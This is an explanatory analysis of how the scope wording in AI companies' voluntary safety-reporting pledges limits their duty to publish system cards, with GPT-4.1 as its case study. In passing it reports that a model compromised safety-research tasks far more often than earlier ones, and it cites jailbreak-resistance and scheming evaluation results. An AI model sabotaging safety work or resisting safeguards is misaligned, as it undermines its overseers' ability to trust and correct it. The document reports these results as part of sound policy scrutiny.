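# How the words "significant" and "frontier" limit AI companies' pledges to publish safety reports on new models

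## What the companies promised to publish

AI companies often publish a document with each new model that describes what the model can do, where it fails and how the company tested it for danger. OpenAI and Anthropic call this document a system card, and Google calls it a model card. In 2023 and 2024, most of the leading developers promised governments that they would publish such documents (the "reporting pledge").

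The best-known version of the pledge, which companies gave to the White House, covers only public releases of new, "significant" models beyond the frontier (roughly, the best models in existence at the time). The part of a pledge that sets these limits is its scope clause, and each limiting word in it is a scope qualifier. If a company releases a model without a safety report, it has either broken its pledge or released a model that the scope clause doesn't cover. Readers need some knowledge of what the company signed to tell which.

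### System cards and model cards

Google researchers proposed the model card in 2018 as a structured summary of the essential facts about a machine-learning model. Google's explanatory page, *Model Cards*, uses the example of a program that identifies dog breeds. From its card, a developer might learn which kinds of photo give the most accurate results, and whether the program can handle photos of dogs that are partly out of view or at odd angles. Cards for generative models, which write text or make images, also cover intended uses, risks, and the steps the developer took to reduce those risks. Google describes today's cards as technical documents for developers, but says companies, regulators and ordinary users can learn from them too.

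Safety reports have no standard format. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) opens with the aim of providing "essential information" about a model's limitations, mitigations and safety performance. Other cards are as long as a book. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) put the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at 319 pages.

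Willison was passing on something that another reader, Jonathon Ready, had found in that card. Anthropic said there that it now limits Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. People who build software on Claude have an interest in knowing this, and they learned it from the card.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It highlights the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety-research tasks. Anthropic had reported this result, but under a headline the Simula team thought too reassuring. The team also found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores, because these depend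 on internal testing tools, proprietary methods or very large computing budgets. A card should therefore be read as a company's account of its own tests, but outside researchers can find awkward results and overstatements in it only if the company publishes it.

### The sixth White House commitment

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by AI companies. They range from testing and cybersecurity to labels for AI-generated images, and the sixth is the reporting pledge. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies commit to report publicly on what their models can do, on their limitations, and on the uses for which they are and are not suitable. They commit to publish a report for every new significant public release within scope. Each report should include four things, and Anthropic (2026), which summarises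 its recent system cards in an online Transparency Hub, offers an example of each:

1. The safety evaluations that the company conducted, including tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make known chemical or biological weapons. It decided to treat the model as able to, and released it with matching safeguards.
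2. Significant limitations in performance that affect where people can appropriately use the model. Anthropic asked Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up. The model got more right than its predecessor, and also gave slightly more wrong answers.
3. A discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 1,350 pairs of political requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides, and checked whether the answers matched in depth and quality.
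4. The results of adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find out whether it is fit for deployment. On one benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5.

Haiku 5.5 is a small, cheap model that Anthropic places below the frontier. Anthropic still published a system card for it, though with a lighter set of biological tests. Companies sometimes publish more than they promised, so a system card is not evidence that the pledge required one.

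The White House text sets no deadline, length or format for the report, and it does not use the term "system card". OpenAI itself linked its system cards to the sixth commitment in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which describes them in nearly the same wording as the commitment and lists those the company had released since signing, including the cards for GPT-4o, the reasoning model o1 and the video generator Sora.

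A published card can also lack some of the promised information. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, seven of them on public reporting, and looked for public evidence that each signatory had met them by the end of 2024. Where an item concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, the model it presents as its most capable or prominent. Every company reported capabilities, as expected, since these help sell the product. OpenAI had the highest overall score, with 25 of 30 items, but two of its five misses were in reporting limitations and domains of appropriate use. OpenAI describes its cards as covering both. The scoring gave no partial credit, so a zero could mean either thin coverage or none.

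Wang and colleagues point out that the sixth commitment is the only one of the eight under which the companies agreed to make information about their conduct public. The first commitment, on testing, includes a promise to disclose testing and safety procedures, but those disclosures are meant to appear in the same reports. If a company doesn't publish a report, outsiders also miss the disclosures promised under the first commitment.

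### Who signed, and when

Companies joined the White House commitments in three rounds. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, endorsed a similar code in October 2023. The British and South Korean governments announced another set of commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

| Pledge | Date | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House, first round | 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
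| White House, second round | 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| G7 code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | No list of signatories in the code |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, IBM, xAI, Mistral AI, G42, Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai |
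| White House, third round | 26 July 2024 | Apple |

AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the first announcement in July, lists the original seven companies. Eight more companies signed a reissued text in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Its sixth commitment is the same as in the July text, but its scope clause compares a new model with the signing company's own best model instead of the industry's best. Apple signed last, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

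Nine companies are on both the White House list and the original Seoul list. xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, is only on the Seoul list. By February 2025, the UK government had added more organisations to its official Seoul page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### The G7 and Seoul versions

The G7 wording is close to the White House's. Under the third action in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, developers should publish transparency reports with meaningful information "for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". The code does not define "significant". The suggested contents follow the same four headings, with risks to human rights added to the evaluations. Unlike in the White House text, developers should also keep reports up to date and make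 them clear enough for the people who deploy and use the system. However, the four headings are only examples, and the code is "voluntary guidance". In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders call on developers to commit to applying it. A company is bound by the code, even morally, only if it has made that commitment. Anthropic has done so, and lists the code in its *Voluntary commitments*.

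The main new promise in the Seoul commitments is that each company will publish a safety framework, a policy on how it tests for severe risks and when it would stop. The line about reporting on models comes earlier in the text, in a list of "current best practices" that the companies affirm. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the full text, they will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

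That list covers the eight White House headings in their original order but omits the explanations under them. It also drops the four required contents and the words "significant" and "release", leaving a general duty to report on frontier models. The companies reserved a right to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. On a plain reading, that exception does not apply to the reporting duty, because it qualifies a separate promise of transparency about risk management.

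The pledge xAI signed only requires it to report a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Someone judging a release of Grok can check whether the company reported these, but cannot hold it to the White House list of contents.

### No penalty and almost no monitor

All of these pledges are voluntary and carry no penalty for companies that ignore them. Wang and colleagues note that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether the White House signatories kept their promises. The G7 code comes closest to having one, because the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, helped the G7 build a voluntary reporting framework that it describes as a "monitoring mechanism" for the code. The framework opened in February 2025, and its first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. But organisations write these reports themselves, about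 how they manage risk in general, so the reports do not settle whether a particular model should have had a card.

The companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action". Biden's executive order on AI had been repealed by 2025, but the repeal left the companies' commitments in place. By early March 2025 Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still meant to honour them.

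Laws now cover some of the same issues. Anthropic has one framework for complying with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and a separate voluntary safety policy. OpenAI covers model reporting in a governance document about its regulatory obligations. It is unclear whether any of this ends the White House pledge, because nothing in its text establishes whose regulations count or who decides whether they cover the same issues.

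No referee decides whether a release falls under the pledge, so the company makes the first decision and outsiders can only argue from the wording. Two releases in 2025 started that argument. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" version about three weeks before publishing its model card. In the meantime, a spokesperson called the card "forthcoming", as Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported. Whether either company broke its pledge depends on whether those labels exempt a release.

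## How to read the scope clause word by word

The sixth White House commitment covers "all new significant model public releases within scope". The White House packed four conditions into that phrase, and a company owes a report only when a release meets every one of them:

1. The model is new. A company that updates an existing model may argue that it has released nothing new.
2. The release is significant. The text contains no definition of the word.
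3. The release is public. A company may let anyone use a model while still calling it a test version.
4. The model is within scope, which means that it is more powerful than a bar described near the top of the document.

A company can justify not publishing a report by disputing any one of the four conditions, so a critic has to establish all of them. A critic can therefore think each condition is likely met and still not have a firm case. Suppose a critic is 80% sure that a release meets each condition, and treats the four as independent. The chance that it meets all of them is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The real figure would be higher, because the conditions overlap (a very powerful model is usually a significant one too).

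The press material leaves out all four conditions. In the White House fact sheet from September 2023, the companies simply commit to reporting their AI systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.

### "Significant" and "major"

The word "significant" appears three more times in the July 2023 text, describing national security threats, the attention that testers should give to certain risks, and limitations in performance. Each time it means "important", which doesn't help readers decide whether a particular release counts as significant.

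The first commitment, on red-teaming (adversarial testing), applies to "all major public releases of new models within scope", with "major" where the reporting commitment has "significant". Lawyers often presume that different words in one document have different meanings. If "major" is the higher bar, a company could owe a report on a release that it never had to red-team. It seems unlikely that the drafters wanted this, because the companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures in the same reports. The two words are probably loose synonyms.

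The word order also leaves it unclear whether "significant" in "new significant model public releases" describes the model or the release. In the red-teaming commitment, by contrast, "major" clearly describes the release and "new" describes the model. A significant model is presumably a capable one, but a significant release could be a modest model released to a hundred million people. A company might therefore call a widely used model insignificant because it is weak, or a strong model insignificant because few people can use it, and outsiders could not use the text to rule out either argument.

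How much "significant" excludes also depends on the scope bar. If a model must beat every other model in the industry, the word excludes almost nothing, because a model that did so could hardly be insignificant. With a lower bar, many small improvements qualify, and "significant" is the main word that excludes them.

Careful readers disagree about this kind of wording. When Wang and colleagues scored the companies, two team members first separately judged all 480 pairs of company and item. They agreed on 363, about 76%. The team said a core source of the disagreements was ambiguity in the commitments and in how they apply to each company. That figure covers all eight commitments, so it doesn't isolate doubt about "significant".

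### Three definitions of scope

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A parenthesis gives the example of models more powerful than any released at the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

A model that only equalled GPT-4 would not have counted. Tim Fist, then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, pointed this out three days after the announcement, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Fist thought the commitments would also leave out narrower systems that lacked GPT-4's breadth. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* likewise described the covered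 models as "general-purpose", but the July text does not use that term. Its mention of DALL-E 2 suggests that at least one kind of narrow system was in scope, with its own threshold to exceed.

The White House text for the eight companies that joined in September 2023 limited the commitments to generative models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Fist had observed in July that the first seven signatories included most of the companies able to build frontier models. An industry-wide threshold would probably have covered no models from most of the eight newcomers, which included Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir.

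The September bar also has a gap, because it depends on the best model a company has "produced", whether or not the company has released it. If a company keeps its strongest model for internal use, its next public model could be the best it has ever offered to customers and still fall below the bar.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 apply only to "frontier AI", which AGORA's copy of the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose model matches the leader's is therefore covered, though it would not be under the July text. But the definition leaves open how many models count as "the most advanced", so a model might have to equal the very best one or, on a looser reading, only belong with the leading group.

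Because the Seoul pledge lacks the White House's other three conditions, a critic only has to show that a model is frontier AI. But the shorter wording also doesn't tie the promise to a release, so the critic has no date from which to count how late a report is.

### Does the July bar move?

In the July text, "current" could mean July 2023 or the day each model is released. If it means July 2023, the text covers every later model that is stronger than those available then, even if that model has since become ordinary. If it means the day of release, the text covers a model only if it is stronger than everything else on the market that day.

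There is a decent case that the bar moves. A frontier moves by nature, and the named models follow an "e.g.", so they are examples. The companies also intended the commitments to last until regulations replaced them, so the drafters may well have written "current" with later readers in mind. Ee and O'Brien thought the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models, and a model slightly better than GPT-4 is now far from the frontier.

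One argument for the fixed bar is that "current" in a dated document normally means current on that date. The phrase "currently released models" also comes with a list of models that were current in July 2023. A drafter who wanted the bar to move could have made that clear by writing "at the time of release".

Lawyers who read the text in July 2023 explained it by reference to the models then available. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) says the commitments would apply only to the "next generation" of models. It also replaces "e.g." with "which means", turning the list of examples into a definition. Fist also compared future systems with "today's best". This commentary is weaker evidence for a fixed bar than it seems, because fixed and moving bars were at the same level that month and nobody had to choose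 between them.

The purpose stated in the sixth commitment is a better guide. In it, the companies acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the AI systems they use. A fixed bar serves that purpose because it covers more and more of the models people use over time, while a moving bar would leave most of them out.

The wording slightly favors the fixed bar. A company that relies on the moving bar has a reasonable argument, but it is choosing the interpretation that requires less of it and should say so openly.

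### Which text applies to the first seven companies?

OpenAI and Google both signed in July 2023. If the September text replaced the July text for all signatories, each company's new models have to be compared with its own earlier models, and the moving bar matters much less.

Some evidence does suggest a single set of commitments. In July 2024 the White House spoke of "the voluntary commitments" from 15 companies, as though they had all promised the same thing. Wang and colleagues wrote that the White House "modified the scope" when the second group joined. They then scored all the companies by one method, which they justified partly by the September wording. The law firm Akin Gump told its clients in *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) that the new commitments were "mirroring" those from July 2023.

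None of this shows that the first seven companies agreed to the new wording. The September fact sheet calls the announcement a "second round" of commitments from eight companies, and lists only those eight as making promises that day. *Moving AI governance forward*, on OpenAI's own website, reprints the commitments with the July scope clause, which also suggests that the first seven did not adopt the new wording. Because a voluntary promise applies only to whoever made it, in the words they used, the first seven should be held to the July text unless there is some sign that they signed again. It is less clear which text applies to Apple, because it joined in 2024, when both texts existed, and "the voluntary commitments" could mean either.

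The exact text could also matter legally. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a company that broke its commitments might face action from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The FTC has power over unfair and deceptive practices and has acted against companies for breaking public promises. Such a case would presumably depend on what the company had told the public, and OpenAI told the public about the July clause.

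### An invented example

Suppose testers can place every model on a single scale of general ability. The best model in July 2023 scored 50. Some years later, the best models from companies A, B and C score 80, 70 and 60. All three companies have released their best models and signed every pledge. B now releases a model that scores 75, and everyone agrees that the model is new, the release is significant and the access is public.

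The table shows whether the company owes a report. It also covers the cases where A releases the same model instead and where B releases a stronger one that scores 80.

| Scope clause | Score needed | B releases a 75 | A releases a 75 | B releases an 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, fixed bar | Above 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| July 2023, moving bar | Above 80 | No | No | No |
| September 2023 | Above the company's own best (70 for B, 80 for A) | Yes | No | Yes |
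| Seoul, strict reading | 80 or above | No | No | Yes |

B's 75 is the best model B has ever made, and it will let customers do things they couldn't do with B's earlier products. B owes a report under the fixed July bar and the September text, but not under the moving July bar or a strict reading of Seoul. B may owe one under a looser reading of Seoul, because its model beats the best models that two of the three companies had.

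If A releases the same model, the September duty doesn't apply, because A already has a better one. The public's right to a report would then depend on which company made the model, even though it could do the same good and harm in either case.

Because the bar moves, a company that never leads never has to report. C could climb from 60 to 65, then to 72 and 79, overtaking B on the way. As long as A stays at 80 or above, C does not have to report on any of these releases. A company with a record-breaking model could avoid reporting on it by holding it back until a rival releases something stronger. The leader is also exempt for every model it sells that scores below its own record.

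### More powerful at what?

The example assumed a single scale, but a new model is often better than its rivals at some tasks and worse at others. The July and September texts both require it to be "overall more powerful", but neither lists tests or gives a rule for adding up the results.

Suppose A's best model scores 80 in coding and 80 in biology, and B's new model scores 95 in coding and 60 in biology. B's model averages 77.5 if both subjects count equally, which is below A's 80, but it averages 81 if coding counts for 60%. Both weightings are reasonable, and the company chooses which one to use.

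The word "overall" means that one better result is not enough. But a single result may be what matters for safety. If B's scores were reversed, with 60 in coding and 95 in biology, its model would still average 77.5 with equal weights, and B would not have to publish a report under the moving bar. Yet this model might be more worrying, because biological weapons are among the risks the companies promised to give significant attention in red-teaming.

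The Seoul definition has the same problem, even though it doesn't contain "overall". A model has to match "the capabilities" of the most advanced models, but the definition doesn't specify whether that means all of their capabilities or only some. B's coding model would meet the definition only if matching A in one subject were enough.

Wang and colleagues scored only flagship models, which they chose using their own judgement and the companies' public descriptions of their models. They acknowledged that other models might also be within scope. Scoring only flagships is a sensible shortcut for comparing 16 companies, but it can't establish whether a particular non-flagship model needed a report.

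### The case for a narrow scope

Companies have good reasons to limit a pledge like this. New dangers are most likely to come from models that can do things no earlier model could. A weaker model usually adds little to what people can already do with existing models. Expert testers are scarce, and a company that has to examine every minor release as closely as a major one will either release fewer models or examine them all badly.

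A narrow scope also made the agreement possible. Fist thought it important to regulate narrower systems too, but said voluntary commitments would be "near impossible" to get because so many more companies can build such systems.

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) measures models by the computation used to train them. About 30 publicly available models were above the EU AI Act's threshold in April 2025. The paper forecasts that between 103 and 306 will be above it by the end of 2028, with each year adding more than the last. The true numbers are probably higher, because the data came from a list of notable models. The paper warns that governments that underestimate this growth may burden too many developers or lack the staff to apply their own rules.

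The same growth is the best practical objection to a fixed July bar, which must by now cover a great many unremarkable models. But Kumar and Manning also tested a moving bar that included every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest one. In their median forecast, that bar would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Unlike the moving July bar, it has a margin, so companies just behind the leader still count. On the invented scale, a margin of ten points below A's 80 would have covered B's 75 and left out C's 60. A margin can therefore keep the scope narrow without exempting everyone but the record-holder.

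The argument about burden is also weaker for reports than for testing. Red-teaming a model properly takes time and skilled people, but the sixth commitment only requires a company to publish the evaluations and adversarial tests it has conducted, so a report on a small release could be short. In *AI #22*, the blogger thezvi noted in July 2023 that the companies were mostly publishing this information already in their system cards, and saw no downside to making it an expectation. The same post predicted that companies would release more specialised systems and be tempted to report less about them.

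## Is the model "frontier" or "significant"? The case of GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, along with two smaller and cheaper versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. At first it offered all three only through its API, the service that developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, is full of benchmark scores, customer testimonials and prices. In *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports looking for any OpenAI statement about the model's safety and finding none.

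A day later, OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

On 14 May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers. It also replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for all users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* (2025). Michelle Pokrass, a research lead at OpenAI, wrote that the company had planned to offer the model only through the API, but users had asked for it in ChatGPT.

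Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a fuller reason that day, quoted in Windows Central's *Am I crazy or is GPT-4.1 the best model for coding?* (2025). He wrote that GPT-4.1 had no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound), had no new ways of interacting with it, and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Heidecke concluded that GPT-4.1's safety considerations, "while substantial, are different from frontier models".

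Neither of Heidecke's tests comes from the White House pledge that OpenAI signed. That pledge has no condition about modalities, and only the September 2023 version, which OpenAI did not sign, compares a model with the company's own best model. If the safety considerations were "substantial", OpenAI also had something to report.

### What OpenAI published instead

On the day GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT, OpenAI launched its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of test results. The hub covers four kinds of text-based test, which measure whether a model refuses forbidden requests, whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training), how often it gets facts wrong, and whose instructions it follows when they conflict.

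The table compares the GPT-4.1 scores that VentureBeat took from the hub with the scores for three older models in OpenAI's February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing forbidden requests, standard set | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Refusing forbidden requests, harder set | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by human testers | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
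| Resisting StrongReject jailbreaks | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Obeying the developer's system message over the user | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

GPT-4.1 scores close to GPT-4o on every row except StrongReject, an academic collection of known attacks. The StrongReject score counts only the top 10% of attack techniques for each question, so GPT-4.1's 0.23 suggests that someone who tried several well-known tricks would often get an unsafe answer. OpenAI updates its tests from time to time, and some of the drop from GPT-4o's 0.37 may come from those changes. But on the hub itself, GPT-4.1 also scored below o3 and the small GPT-4o mini.

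The hub covers only part of what a report should include under the White House text. It has the results of adversarial tests, some of the safety evaluations, and one important limitation, the rate of factual errors. It has nothing on bias or on whether GPT-4.1 could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The results also appeared a month after the model's release. OpenAI calls the hub a "snapshot" and tells readers to consider it alongside its system cards, but it published no system card for GPT-4.1.

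The same page describes these tests as part of how OpenAI decides whether to deploy a model. If OpenAI followed its usual practice, it already had at least some of these scores in April.

### Was GPT-4.1 above the bar?

The launch post is the best place to start, because OpenAI chose the tests and ran them itself. A selection of its results, in percent:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
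|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Aider polyglot, diff format (editing code) | 52.9 | 18.2 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| MultiChallenge (instructions over a long conversation) | 38.3 | 27.8 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 39.9 |

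All four comparison models were already public on 14 April. The post's appendix has 15 results on academic knowledge, coding and instruction following. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on all 15. It lost to o1 on 12, and its three wins over o1 were all in software engineering. It lost to o3-mini on 10. Only 14 results are available for GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.1 won four of them, tied one and lost nine.

GPT-4.1's SWE-bench score leaves out 23 of the 500 problems because OpenAI could not run them on its systems. Counting those 23 as failures would lower the score to 52.1%, still above o3-mini's reported score.

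If the July 2023 text sets a fixed bar, GPT-4.1 passes, because it was clearly stronger than the models of that time. It beat GPT-4o across the board, and GPT-4o was newer and better than GPT-4.

The July 2023 text sets a standard that rises as the strongest models improve. GPT-4.1 was not the strongest model on the market in April 2025, because o1 was ahead of it on most tests. OpenAI's post doesn't mention rival companies' models, but outsiders made the comparison. Mowshowitz noted that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the MultiChallenge test with 51.9%. He also quotes tests by the research group Epoch AI, which scored GPT-4.1 at 5.5% on a set of expert-level mathematics problems. That was the best result among models that don't reason at length, but o3-mini got 11%.

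**The September 2023 text.** GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's best model either. It was less capable than o1, and OpenAI was almost ready to release o3.

GPT-4.1 arguably qualified as "frontier" under the Seoul commitments, if matching the most advanced models in one important area is enough. It did not match them overall, but OpenAI's post calls it "a leading model for coding" and reports a new record on a test of understanding long videos.

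Calling GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" is fair in ordinary usage and is a good defense under the moving bar. It does not help OpenAI under the fixed bar, which the wording of the July text slightly favors.

### Which day counts?

A standard that changes over time has to be applied as of a particular date, and GPT-4.1 had at least three possible dates. Willison noted that developers had been using the model for two weeks before its official launch, under the code name Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. OpenAI released it in the API on 14 April and in ChatGPT on 14 May.

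OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1 became available in the API, so Amdo could not have cited o3 as an existing public model, though Heidecke could a month later. The date did not change the overall result, because o1 already led. But GPT-4.1 did have the best SWE-bench score of the models in OpenAI's table when it launched. In a closer case, the choice of date could decide whether the company owed a report.

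### Was it new, significant and public?

Even under the fixed bar, OpenAI owed a report only if the release met the other three conditions. Two of them, that the models be new and the release public, are fairly easy to judge from OpenAI's own announcement. In it, OpenAI introduces "three new models" and makes them available to "all developers". Someone might argue that an API release isn't public because ordinary consumers can't use it, but consumers have been able to use GPT-4.1 since 14 May.

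Whether GPT-4.1 is "significant" is harder to judge. OpenAI called it "a significant step forward in the practical application of AI" and described it as significantly better than GPT-4o at a variety of coding tasks. These phrases are weak evidence for a critic to cite, because companies use the word freely in marketing and nobody at OpenAI was interpreting a White House document when they wrote the post.

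OpenAI's actions are better evidence. It announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API in July because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at a much lower cost. It then gave the mini version to all ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-4.1 stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, and the API did not change at that point. A model is significant in any normal sense if it replaces the company's largest model for developers and subscribers can use it for nine months.

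On balance, OpenAI probably should have published a report on GPT-4.1 under the July pledge, though a reader who prefers the moving bar can reasonably conclude the opposite from the same text. The hub reduced the harm of the omission but did not fully make up for it.

### GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" either

OpenAI had used the same words seven weeks earlier about GPT-4.5, which did get a system card. OpenAI (2025) published the card on 27 February, the day it released the model as a research preview. The first version included the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (large language model). OpenAI removed that line within hours.

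The card's explanation was much like the one Heidecke later gave for GPT-4.1. According to the card, GPT-4.5 had no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models and did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research (a tool that researches questions online) on most tests for severe risks.

OpenAI still reported on GPT-4.5 at length. The card covers refusals, jailbreaks, factual errors and bias. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, judged GPT-4.5 a lower scheming risk than o1. The evaluator METR had seven days with an earlier version of the model and estimated that it could complete tasks of about 30 minutes with 50% reliability. OpenAI also gave the model 12 attempts at each of more than 100 hacking challenges. It solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level.

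OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.5 a frontier model, but testing it still produced results worth reporting. OpenAI found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It rated the model's overall risk as medium, with medium ratings for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI could reasonably have treated the two models differently because GPT-4.5 was the largest language model it had made, and nobody could be sure in advance what the extra scale would do. GPT-4.1 was a cheaper model aimed at everyday work. If this was OpenAI's reason, though, its criterion was size, and "not a frontier model" was only a loose label for that. Amdo and Heidecke didn't mention size.

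OpenAI gave developers using GPT-4.5 three months to switch to another model and suggested GPT-4.1. Those who followed the suggestion moved from a preview with a full safety report to a finished product without one.

### The case for not publishing a card

OpenAI has a better argument than the spokesperson's one sentence suggests, because new dangers tend to come from the most capable models. OpenAI tests for severe dangers under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. When it released o3, it concluded that the model did not reach the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If that is right, a model less capable than o3 is very unlikely to reach any of the three thresholds.

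Later events fit this argument. OpenAI began treating more capable products as High in biological and chemical risk later in 2025. The *ChatGPT agent* card describes this as a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI took the same approach with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

Earlier cards also gave readers a decent idea of what to expect from GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.5 card showed that OpenAI's models without long reasoning were much easier to jailbreak than o1. Amdo may have been hinting at this with the phrase "separate system card", though OpenAI did not point developers to a particular card to use instead.

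OpenAI was also about to release o3 and o4-mini, where a mistake could have been much more serious. Mowshowitz, who criticized the missing card, assumed that OpenAI's safety staff were busy with those two models and found this understandable. He also saw "very little marginal risk" in GPT-4.1, given what was already available.

All of this is a good reason for a short report. OpenAI could have explained in a paragraph why it thought GPT-4.1 was below the High thresholds. Mowshowitz would have settled for one sentence confirming that the company had run its tests and found no added risk. Without that confirmation, outsiders had to assume that the safeguards on earlier models also worked on GPT-4.1.

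The argument from capability also addresses only part of what the pledge covers. Because o3 is smarter than GPT-4.1, readers can infer something about GPT-4.1's most dangerous capabilities, but much less about where GPT-4.1 makes mistakes, whether it is biased, or how easily someone can talk it into helping with a crime.

### Is a weaker model safer?

How much harm a model can do depends on what information it can provide, how readily it provides it, and what safeguards the company has put around it. Suppose two models can both explain how to make an illegal drug, but the stronger one refuses and the weaker one complies after a single follow-up question. The weaker model is more useful to a criminal, even though it would score lower on almost every benchmark.

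In a joint exercise in June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini.

Anthropic used three methods, according to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*:

- Automated agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with each model, often long ones in unusual settings.
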